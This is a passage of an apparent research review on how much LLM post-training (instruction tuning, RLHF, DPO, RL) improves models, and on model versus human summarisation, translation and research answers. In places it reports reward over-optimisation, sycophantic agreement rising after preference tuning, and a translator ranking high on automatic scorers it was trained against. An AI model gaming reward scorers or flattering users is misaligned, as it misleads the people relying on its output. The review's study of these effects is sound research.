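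Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Judges tended to prefer LIMA to this version of Alpaca. In a smaller experiment, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either unfiltered or filtered for quality and style. ChatGPT graded the model's output half a point higher on a six-point scale when the training answers were filtered. These results are good evidence that tuning on a small set of carefully chosen examples can work better than tuning on a much larger set chosen with little care.

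LIMA's results are weaker evidence against human feedback. Zhou and colleagues did not also train the model with RLHF, so nobody knows how much it would have gained. People's preferences also helped select its training examples, because Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each Stack Exchange question and required a score of at least 10 from users' votes.

### Prompting instead of training

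Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to do without any post-training. They first measured how far an assistant's words differ from what its base model would have written. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which had undergone RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At every token, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and differences were rarer later in an answer.

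These percentages probably understate the difference a user would see. The base model was given the assistant's own words at each step, so it never had to write an answer on its own. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the answer begins with "Here" or "I cannot".

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three example exchanges. They called the method URIAL. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The averages were:

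| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (instruction tuning) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

For the smallest Llama model, the prompt closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the base model and the RLHF assistant. For the other two models, prompting did better than training. Lin and colleagues' comparisons with human judges supported the same conclusion.

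The prompt still depends partly on human feedback, though. Lin and colleagues wrote its three examples to imitate the way ChatGPT arranges its answers in lists, which they attribute to its training on human preferences. They knew this style was popular partly because of RLHF.

They also found signs that instruction tuning can damage a model's knowledge, and so carry an alignment tax of its own. With the URIAL prompt, the base version of Mistral-7b correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the instruction-tuned version denied that the name had changed. Lin and colleagues cite a more drastic case from earlier research, in which tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Super-NaturalInstructions cut its score on a reasoning test from 36.9 to 2.8.

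*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested the URIAL prompt on more base models, using MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the prompted models came close to their official instruction-tuned versions, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, fully matched them. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn, possibly because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. Lin and colleagues themselves expect that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require training.

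### Human feedback on top of instruction tuning

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the same model receives instruction tuning first and human feedback second, which neither LIMA nor URIAL shows. They tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, then had it write two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions. Crowd workers chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers used these choices to train the model in several ways. Crowd workers then compared each version's answers to 805 instructions with those of DaVinci003. The workers had to pick a winner, so the win rates include no ties.

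| Version of LLaMA 7B | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% |
| Instruction tuning, 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| Instruction tuning, 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| First 10,000 examples, then imitation of the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| First 10,000 examples, then best of 1,024 answers by reward score | 50.7% |
| First 10,000 examples, then RLHF with PPO | 55.1% |

Instruction tuning produced most of the gain. On the log-odds scale that reward models use, it raised the base model's score by 2.4 points, and RLHF added another 0.4. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF version would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. InstructGPT won 73% of such comparisons, but its base model was 25 times larger and its reward model was trained on many more human choices.

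The smaller gain from RLHF still matters because further imitation did not produce it. Five times as many examples brought no improvement, and training the model to imitate the answers people had preferred made it worse. The gain came from the reward model, which helped even when it was only used to pick one of 1,024 answers from the unchanged language model.

Human choices also worked better than GPT-4's. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues trained with PPO again, using GPT-4's choices in place of the crowd workers'. Human judges preferred the result to DaVinci003 only 50% of the time, about five percentage points less often than with the human choices. A stronger AI judge might have narrowed the difference since.

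Some of the gain may come from longer answers. RLHF more than doubled the average length of answers, and crowd workers tended to prefer longer ones. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the instruction-tuned model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. The RLHF version gave a numbered list with a sentence or two about each cause. Many readers would find this more useful, though it doesn't include any more causes.

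How much the same comparisons help can also depend on the algorithm. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models with both methods on identical data, and PPO did better on every dataset. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 points higher in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. With preferences from Stack Exchange, PPO improved on the instruction-tuned model, but DPO did not.

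People can also give richer feedback than a choice between two answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators marked specific passages in an answer, which were then revised one at a time. Human judges rated models trained on pairs of an answer and its revision higher than models trained on ordinary choices between two answers. Experiments that use only such choices may therefore underestimate how much human feedback can improve a model.

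### Stage by stage in open models

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published the version after each training stage for two families of models, so the improvement can be broken down in more detail. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in *Tülu 3*, while Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their own in *Olmo 3*. Both teams used instruction tuning, then preference tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL), mainly with checkable answers. The table gives scores for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct.

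| Test | Tülu 3: instruction tuning | Tülu 3: + DPO | Tülu 3: + RL | Olmo 3.1: instruction tuning | Olmo 3.1: + DPO | Olmo 3.1: + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
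| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference tuning had by far its largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Tülu 3 gained 19 points and Olmo 3.1 gained 27. Preference tuning slightly lowered both models' safety scores and hardly changed how well they followed precise instructions. Reinforcement learning helped most in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school competition, Olmo 3.1's score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 with preference tuning and then to 57.9 with reinforcement learning. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by ten points during reinforcement learning.

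Because the stages build on one another, a table like this cannot show whether one stage would have helped as much without another. Ettinger and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 70.1 over ten tests after instruction tuning. Preference tuning alone raised the average to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and both together to 74.1. Each stage added slightly less when combined with the other, so the model mostly learned different things from each. These figures come from single runs, and some of the differences are small.

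These results are seriously limited as an answer to this question because they measure preference tuning with hardly any human preferences. For Tülu 3, a language model judged which answers were better. Many of Olmo 3's pairs were made without any judging, by taking the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Olmo 3 Instruct also learned from pairs that a GPT model had judged.

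The Olmo experiments support one argument for learning from comparisons, which is that a model can learn things from the contrast between good and poor answers that it can't learn by imitating good ones. Ettinger and colleagues' reasoning model got worse when they trained it to imitate more answers from the large Qwen model, but it improved when they paired Qwen's answers with poor ones and used DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) likewise found that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. With an AI judge, DPO raised a model's average score from 0.506 to 0.552 when pairs were chosen randomly, and to 0.643 with the best method of choosing them.

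Preference tuning can also introduce faults that people often blame on human feedback. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrongly agreed with a user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. It rose more with preference pairs from large and small Qwen models than with pairs judged by a GPT model, so sycophancy can spread without human labellers who favour it.

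Better supervised examples can sometimes improve a model as much as the later training stages do. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checked the factual claims in answers from the same 7-billion-parameter model. After DPO, the model made more claims that the evidence supported, but it also refused more often. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of supported claims. However, the base model reached a higher share than any of the official versions after only instruction tuning, on answers rewritten to fit the knowledge already in the model.

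### How to divide the credit

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Tülu 3's scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, give this some support because they barely changed between instruction tuning and the final version.

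Lambert, who helped build both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks the hypothesis is wrong because post-training now changes more than style. Olmo's gains on the AIME are hard to describe as a change of format. Post-training is also no longer the small addition it was for InstructGPT. It took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including repeated runs to find good settings.

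The two sides partly disagree about what it means for a model to have an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring the length of the program that must be added to a model to make it perform a task well. In tests on the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the base models could perform strongly, but they needed much longer programs than the post-trained versions. By this measure, the base model already has the ability, though it may be so hard to bring out that a user would never see it.

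Post-training can also make information harder to use. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that some models, including the reasoning version of Olmo 3, had less information available at the point of answering than before post-training, although they still represented the text well.

Most of what an assistant knows comes from its base model, and its shift from continuing text to answering requests comes mostly from instruction tuning. Human feedback then makes the answers more appealing to people like those who gave it. Such people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its instruction-tuned version 73% of the time. Some of that gain comes from length and style, and training on human feedback can weaken other abilities. The large improvements in mathematics since then have come more from checkable rewards and from pairs of strong and weak answers than from people's choices.

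This division is based on a few experiments, and those with human feedback used models that are now years old. Outsiders usually cannot make the comparison for the leading commercial models, because the developers do not release the versions from before and after each stage.

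## Do models summarise and translate as well as people?

Researchers can compare model summaries and translations with human work more directly than they can most other answers, because many human versions already exist and researchers can pay people to write more. By early 2023, judges rated an instruction-tuned model's news summaries about as highly as those of paid freelance writers. In a large 2025 evaluation of translations, at least one AI system outranked the professional translation in nine of 15 language pairs, and the professional translation alone ranked first in five. Both results depend on who wrote the human version and who judged it.

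### Summarising Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported the first clear case of people preferring a model's summaries to the human reference. They used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Filtering left 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They first trained models to imitate these summaries, then applied RLHF with PPO, using about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers judged how well each summary would inform someone who could not read the post.

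Labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by users in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation won 43%. A perfect imitator would win only about half the time against the people it imitates, so a result below half is not surprising. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries were longer than the users', but labellers still preferred them in about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. They gave its summaries the top mark of seven out of seven 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the users' summaries.

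The users' summaries were not hard to beat. One user asked for tips about going to the beach on his first ever date, and mentioned that he had once had a girlfriend for three years without any dating. His summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could mislead readers. The larger RLHF model wrote that it was his first ever date, that he would be cycling to the beach, and that he wanted to know what to do and bring.

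The experiment gives good evidence that human feedback improved the summaries, because the imitation and RLHF models started from the same base models. It does not show that feedback is the best use of labellers' time, because the comparisons took thousands of hours and Stiennon and colleagues could not also collect an equivalent amount of carefully written summaries for a model to imitate.

### When the reward model is optimised too hard

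Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a language model is optimised too far for reward. They trained several language models using an earlier version of their reward model and KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those written by users.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. Further optimisation raised their predicted ratings, but labellers liked them less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is called over-optimisation, and one purpose of the KL penalty is to limit it.

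Even the final reward model was biased towards length. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a language model on such scores encourages it to write more than people want.

ROUGE, an older standard automatic measure, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human reference. When Stiennon and colleagues chose summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model.

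### Weak references and false parity

The models trained on Reddit came close to the human reference summaries on news from CNN and the Daily Mail. The larger RLHF model nearly matched a model of the same size trained on those references, although its summaries were about half as long. But labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, so coming close to the references is weak evidence that the models summarise as well as people.

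A win rate depends on the difference in quality between two texts, so a model can reach 50% against a weak human reference without writing as well as a skilled person. Suppose a model's summaries are one point better than a hasty reference on the reward scale and one point worse than an editor's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would win 73% of comparisons with the reference and 27% with the editor's summaries.

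In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) examined the reference summaries in two standard collections and then paid for better ones. The CNN and Daily Mail references are bullet-point highlights that accompanied the articles on the websites. In XSUM, a collection of BBC articles, the reference is the bold sentence at the top of each article. The compilers removed that sentence from the article, so a reference can contain facts that the remaining text does not support. Crowd workers found only 37% of XSUM references faithful to the article. When Zhang and colleagues put five of these references in a prompt as examples, the faithfulness of their best model's summaries fell from 97% to 77%.

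They then hired six freelancers, who had written things like blog posts and product descriptions, to summarise articles in about 50 words for $4 each. Crowd workers rated all three kinds of summary, though the freelancers' ratings cover a smaller sample of articles:

| Summaries | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
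| Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |

The model did much better than the standard references and about as well as the freelancers. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of similar length, judges also preferred the model and the freelancers about equally often. But they hardly agreed on individual pairs (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), because some judges consistently favoured the model and others the freelancers.

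Instruct Davinci's summaries were therefore roughly as good as the freelancers', but still very different from them. The passages the model copied from an article averaged 12.1 words, compared with 2.1 for the freelancers, who mostly used their own words. One freelancer who also served as a judge preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though they were quite unlike their own.

Zhang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning mattered more than size. An instruction-tuned model with about 350 million parameters scored 4.02 for coherence on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 2.65 and often did not follow the request, though its coherence score rose to 3.95 with five examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues thought that human feedback might have contributed to the instruction-tuned models' results, but OpenAI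 had not fully disclosed how it trained them. The comparison therefore shows that post-training helped, but cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF.

### Summaries of scientific research

News articles are a fairly easy test, since a summary can often stay close to the opening paragraphs. In a scientific paper, the conditions attached to a finding matter as much as the finding. If a drug reduced pain in 40 women over 65, "the drug reduces pain" is shorter and easier to read, but far broader than what the experiment showed.

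Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

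These rates compare summaries with their sources, so they do not by themselves measure how much more often models overgeneralise than people do. Models released since may also behave differently. Still, the rates are a good reason not to assume the news result holds for science. A reader who sees two summaries without the paper could easily prefer the one with the bolder claim, and could not tell what it had left out.

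### Professional translators in 2025

The most thorough comparisons of human and machine translation come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly competition. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Professional agencies supplied human translations, and judges assessed these together with the leading systems' translations. The judges were usually asked only to look for errors. For news, speech and social media, the organisers chose texts they expected to be hard to translate.

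Most judges used error-span annotation. They read the source and the translation, highlighted each error, marked it as minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Highlighting the errors first should make the scores more reliable. For two language pairs, judges instead categorised each error and a formula calculated the score, with 0 meaning no errors.

The table gives the results for the 15 pairs with a professional translation. The best system was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table names another. A range of ranks means that the statistical test found no significant difference between the translation and those ranked near it.

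| Language pair | Professional score | Best system's score | Professional rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 1 |
| Japanese to Chinese (error formula) | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English to Korean (error formula) | −1.9 | −2.5 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) | 1–3 |
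| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 11–13 |

Some of these rankings are less informative than they seem. In Maasai, both translations scored below 10 and the judges barely agreed. In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini outscored the professional translation on fiction, social media and speech, but scored 0.9 on news, where the professional translation scored 74.7. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which probably explains the low news score. The professional translator ranked first in Egyptian Arabic more because of that mistake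 than because of better translation overall.

The results also varied by type of text. Gemini had a higher average score than the professional translation in 12 of 15 pairs on speech and 12 of 15 on social media, but in only eight of 15 on news and five of 13 on fiction. The professional translation scored 96.8 to Gemini's 72.3 on Estonian fiction, but 49.5 to Gemini's 74.8 on Russian speech. The fiction result rests on very little text, since all the English fiction came from two chapters of one amateur story. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that a method based on marking errors may give a high score to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

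A small follow-up on Serbian supports this concern. A translation researcher reviewed 40 documents again, marking exceptionally natural passages as well as errors. About 4% of the words in the professional translation were in exceptionally natural passages, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini and 1% or less for several other leading systems. The official scores may have underrated the professional translation, although Gemini still came out ahead of it. GemTrans, a middle-ranked system that also made many grammatical errors, had the largest share, at 5.7%.

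### Who judged the translations

The professionals' results also vary with the judges. In six of the 15 pairs, the judges were mostly professional translators, and the human translation came first or tied for first in five. In the other nine, the judges were linguists, researchers and students at a Czech university, or bilingual speakers on the crowd-work platform Toloka, and the human translation came first only in Egyptian Arabic. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the pairs also differ in language, translation agency and how well AI systems handle the language. English to Chinese doesn't fit the pattern, since professional translators and linguists ranked the human version below ten systems.

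Independent research gives some reason to take the pattern seriously. Like earlier researchers, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) found in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that diverge from a reference and to favour literal machine translations. WMT's judges worked from the source text instead of a reference, so this bias may not affect them as strongly.

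Kocmi and colleagues note that the professional translations may contain errors and do not necessarily get the checking that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. A system that ranks above them has therefore outranked ordinary agency work on difficult texts. The rankings are also weak evidence about RLHF in particular, because WMT compared only finished systems.

### The 2026 evaluation

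People seemed to do better in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the standings from WMT's published judgements. Translations that people had written from scratch had the highest average score. Translations that people had made by correcting machine output came second when every document counted equally, but eighth, behind six AI systems, when every passage counted equally.

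WMT had human translations for only six of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied. Three of the six were English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where professionals had already led in 2025. The human average is therefore based on different, possibly more favourable, texts than the AI systems' averages, and Kanojia and colleagues treat the overall ranking as descriptive only.

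They also compared their own entry with human translations of the same passages, which is a fairer test. The entry scored 5.7 points below the human translations written from scratch. The gap was 14.3 points on speech and 3.6 elsewhere, and on software text the two were indistinguishable. However, the entry was weaker than the best systems because an automatic scorer had assembled it from the output of seven models and often chose poor translations from the smaller ones. Where the scorer chose translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entry came within about two points of the six strongest AI systems.

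### Training translators on preferences

Developers of translation systems often replace people's comparisons with a quality-estimation model, which predicts how people would rate a translation of a given source text. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* introduces Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO that takes its preferences from such a model. Training with this method improved a multilingual translator in all its languages, even when the preference data covered only some of them, and human judges confirmed the improvement. This suggests that the translator learned something general about what makes a good translation, beyond corrections to particular words or phrases.

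Tencent trained Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, first on translations by several stronger models and then using GRPO with rewards from automatic scorers. In the 2025 WMT competition, it was the best of the small, openly available systems in ten language pairs. The automatic ranking put it first among all systems in every pair but one, but human judges placed it lower, between eighth and twelfth in English to Japanese, for example. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the automatic ranking favoured it because it had been trained with scorers similar to those used for the ranking. Before the human results were in, the organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use such scorers to choose among several candidate translations.

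Kanojia and colleagues had a more obvious version of this problem when they used scorers this way. Of 198 texts that should have been in Kazakh, their first method selected a Russian translation for 51, because the scorers rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. They fixed this by penalising translations in the wrong language, but subtler errors remained. The scorer they relied on most rated a small Google model, TranslateGemma, above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but human judges gave the selected TranslateGemma translations an average of 54.1 and the selected Gemini translations 80.9.

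### How the two tasks compare

Over-optimisation therefore affects both summarisation and translation, whether a developer trains a model on a learned score or only uses the score to pick the best of many outputs. In both tasks, judges can also check the model's text against a source, and those who do are less likely to reward a fluent but false answer.

Errors are easier to define in translation than in summarisation. A translator should carry over everything in the source, so a judge can point to a missing or wrong word. A summary has to leave out most of the source, and competent writers disagree about what to keep. This disagreement may be why Zhang and colleagues' judges differed according to personal taste once the obvious faults had gone. It also makes omissions harder to penalise, including the dropped conditions that Peters and Chin-Yee found.

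The human work that models are compared with has usually been stronger in translation than in summarisation. WMT commissions translations from professional agencies, while the human summaries have often come from Reddit users or a website's bullet points. However, translation results are harder to generalise. The same Gemini model scored 10 points below the professional translation in Icelandic and 13 points above it in Russian.

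## Do models answer questions and give advice as well as knowledgeable people?

Judges who don't know the source often prefer model answers to those of knowledgeable people, on everyday questions and some specialist ones. In a 2026 comparison, law professors rated AI answers to students' questions above those of their colleagues. The clearest exception is literature review drafts, where researchers chose the human draft in 77% of the comparisons in which they had a preference. Some of the other results come from lay judges, who can say which advice they would rather follow but may not notice when it is wrong.

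### Everyday questions

OpenAI tested early on whether human feedback could make a model answer questions better than the people who had taught it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a summary that included the question and part of the current page, then issued a command, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer based on the passages it had quoted.

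Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, and Nakano and colleagues used most of these comparisons to train a reward model. In the best version, the language model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-n selection, and Dubois and colleagues later used it with 1,024 answers.

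Judges preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own in 56% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The selected answers also beat those of the model trained only by imitation in 68% of comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the imitation model would have won only about 37% of comparisons against the demonstrators. Human feedback therefore seems to have taken the model from clearly worse than the demonstrators to slightly better. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less, winning 58% of comparisons against imitation. Selection may have helped more because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites before the reward model chose among the results.

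The same system won 69% of comparisons with the highest-voted Reddit answers. Nakano and colleagues consider this result less meaningful than the 56%. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers. People also go to the forum for original explanations in simple terms, which was not what the judges were looking for. The researchers removed the model's references because Reddit answers rarely have any, and this made false claims harder to spot. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that the judges had been told not to open.

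The demonstrators were a fairer comparison because they had the same browser and similar instructions. But the judges followed the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, which gave the model an advantage in matching their preferences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. People did better than both WebGPT and GPT-3.

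Soon after ChatGPT's release, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected paired answers on a much larger scale for *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* They took questions that people had already answered and entered each one into ChatGPT in a new conversation. For the ELI5 questions, they added "Explain like I'm five" to the prompt. The resulting collection, HC3, contains 24,322 questions in English and 12,853 in Chinese.

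Only some of the human answers came from specialists, the "experts" of the title. About 70% of the English questions came from ELI5, and others paired a term with its Wikipedia entry. The judges were not specialists either. Guo and colleagues called eight of their volunteers experts because they used ChatGPT frequently. These volunteers saw about 30 pairs of answers from each source, imagined that they had asked the question, and chose the more helpful answer. The table shows the English results outside medicine.

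| Source of questions | Human answer, average words | ChatGPT answer, average words | ChatGPT more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 134 | 195 | 59% |
| WikiQA (short factual questions) | 35 | 132 | 72% |
| Wikipedia (computing terms) | 229 | 208 | 71% |
| Finance | 202 | 226 | 60% |

In Chinese, the volunteers preferred ChatGPT's answers in 75% of comparisons on finance, 67% on psychology and 56% on law. Medicine was the exception; volunteers preferred the human answers in both languages.

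Length alone does not explain these preferences. Volunteers preferred ChatGPT's psychology answers even though they were about a third shorter than the human ones. They preferred its legal answers only slightly, though these were five times as long. With so few questions in each field, that slight preference could easily be due to chance.

ChatGPT tended to define the main concept, work through the question in order and finish with a summary. It stayed neutral and answered the question as worded, whereas people gave opinions, wandered off the subject and sometimes answered what they thought the asker wanted to know. When people gave advice, they often cited particular laws, books or papers. ChatGPT sometimes invented legal provisions. Guo and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's long, detailed answers to RLHF, but they did not test a version without it.

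These differences made it hard to keep the comparison blind. Frequent users correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 90% of the time when they saw a pair of English answers, and were right 81% of the time when they saw only one. Volunteers who had never heard of ChatGPT did no better than chance (48%) with a single answer. The helpfulness judges were frequent users, so they probably knew which answer was ChatGPT's.

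### Questions about research

Questions about current research are harder for both models and experts, because the answer may depend on papers that a model has never seen and that an expert needs time to find. For *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, physics and biomedicine, who wrote 108 questions in their own fields. They answered the questions with citations and without help from language models, taking 56 minutes per answer on average. Sixteen researchers, including these 12, then compared the answers with those of three AI systems, but none judged answers to their own questions.

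OpenScholar searches 45 million papers and passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which drafts an answer. The model then writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if something is missing, revises the answer and checks its citations. Asai and colleagues tested this procedure with an unmodified GPT-4o and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained for the task. They also tested GPT-4o without the search. The table shows how the answers from each system compared with the researchers' answers.

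| System | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with the trained 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

*Nature* published the study in February 2026, and the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) gives the same win rates.

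GPT-4o's improvement from 32% to 70% came from searching the literature and from the drafting and checking that followed. It could not have come from training, because the model was the same in both cases. Without the search, GPT-4o's answers covered too little, and most of the papers it cited did not exist (79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine).

An automatic test on 100 computer science questions separates the effects of retrieval and training for the smaller model. Llama scored 41.9 out of 100 for correctness by itself and 46.7 with a simple search. The full OpenScholar procedure raised this to 49.4, and training the model for the task added about two more points. Training had a larger effect on citation accuracy, raising the score from 42.3 to 47.9, though removing the step that ranks passages by relevance lowered that score by much more. The training was instruction tuning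 on a mixture of existing examples and new ones written by a larger Llama model. OpenScholar's results are therefore good evidence for retrieval but provide little evidence about human feedback.

OpenScholar's answers were also longer. In the published study, its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026). To test whether length swayed the judges, Asai and colleagues took the GPT-4o version's answers to 50 of the questions and had GPT-4o shorten them to about 333 words. Judges rated the short answers at least as good as the researchers' 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full answers. Length itself was therefore not decisive, although the short answers still drew on a wider search than a person could manage in an hour. Judges who explained their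 choices mentioned coverage most often. They also complained that some papers the systems cited were outdated or less relevant than the standard work on the subject.

In a study of longer work, by contrast, judges favored human drafts over those written by AI systems. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, had 105 people with experience writing papers on AI compare anonymous drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. The systems included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several "deep research" agents, which search and write in many steps. The systems' drafts won 208 of 904 comparisons with human drafts (23%), excluding ties and cases where the judge rejected both.

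That figure pools strong and weak systems, but even the best, GPT-5.2, ranked below the human drafts on every criterion. The table shows the ratings, which Zhao and colleagues calculated from the comparisons in the same way as chess ratings.

| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 29 |
| Coverage of the literature | 1,787 | 1,633 | 155 |
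| Structure | 1,503 | 1,322 | 180 |
| Suggestions for research | 1,522 | 1,273 | 249 |
| Overall usefulness | 1,669 | 1,449 | 220 |

GPT-5.2 nearly matched the human drafts in supporting its claims with citations, but it was much weaker at organising a field and finding gaps that were not obvious. The two studies' results may therefore differ because of the task. A system can answer a narrow question well by collecting the relevant findings, but to write a good review it must also work out how they fit together and what is missing. The human drafts may also have been stronger than the human answers in the OpenScholar study, where researchers spent only about an hour on each. Zhao and colleagues mainly tested reviews of AI research, so the result may not hold for other fields.

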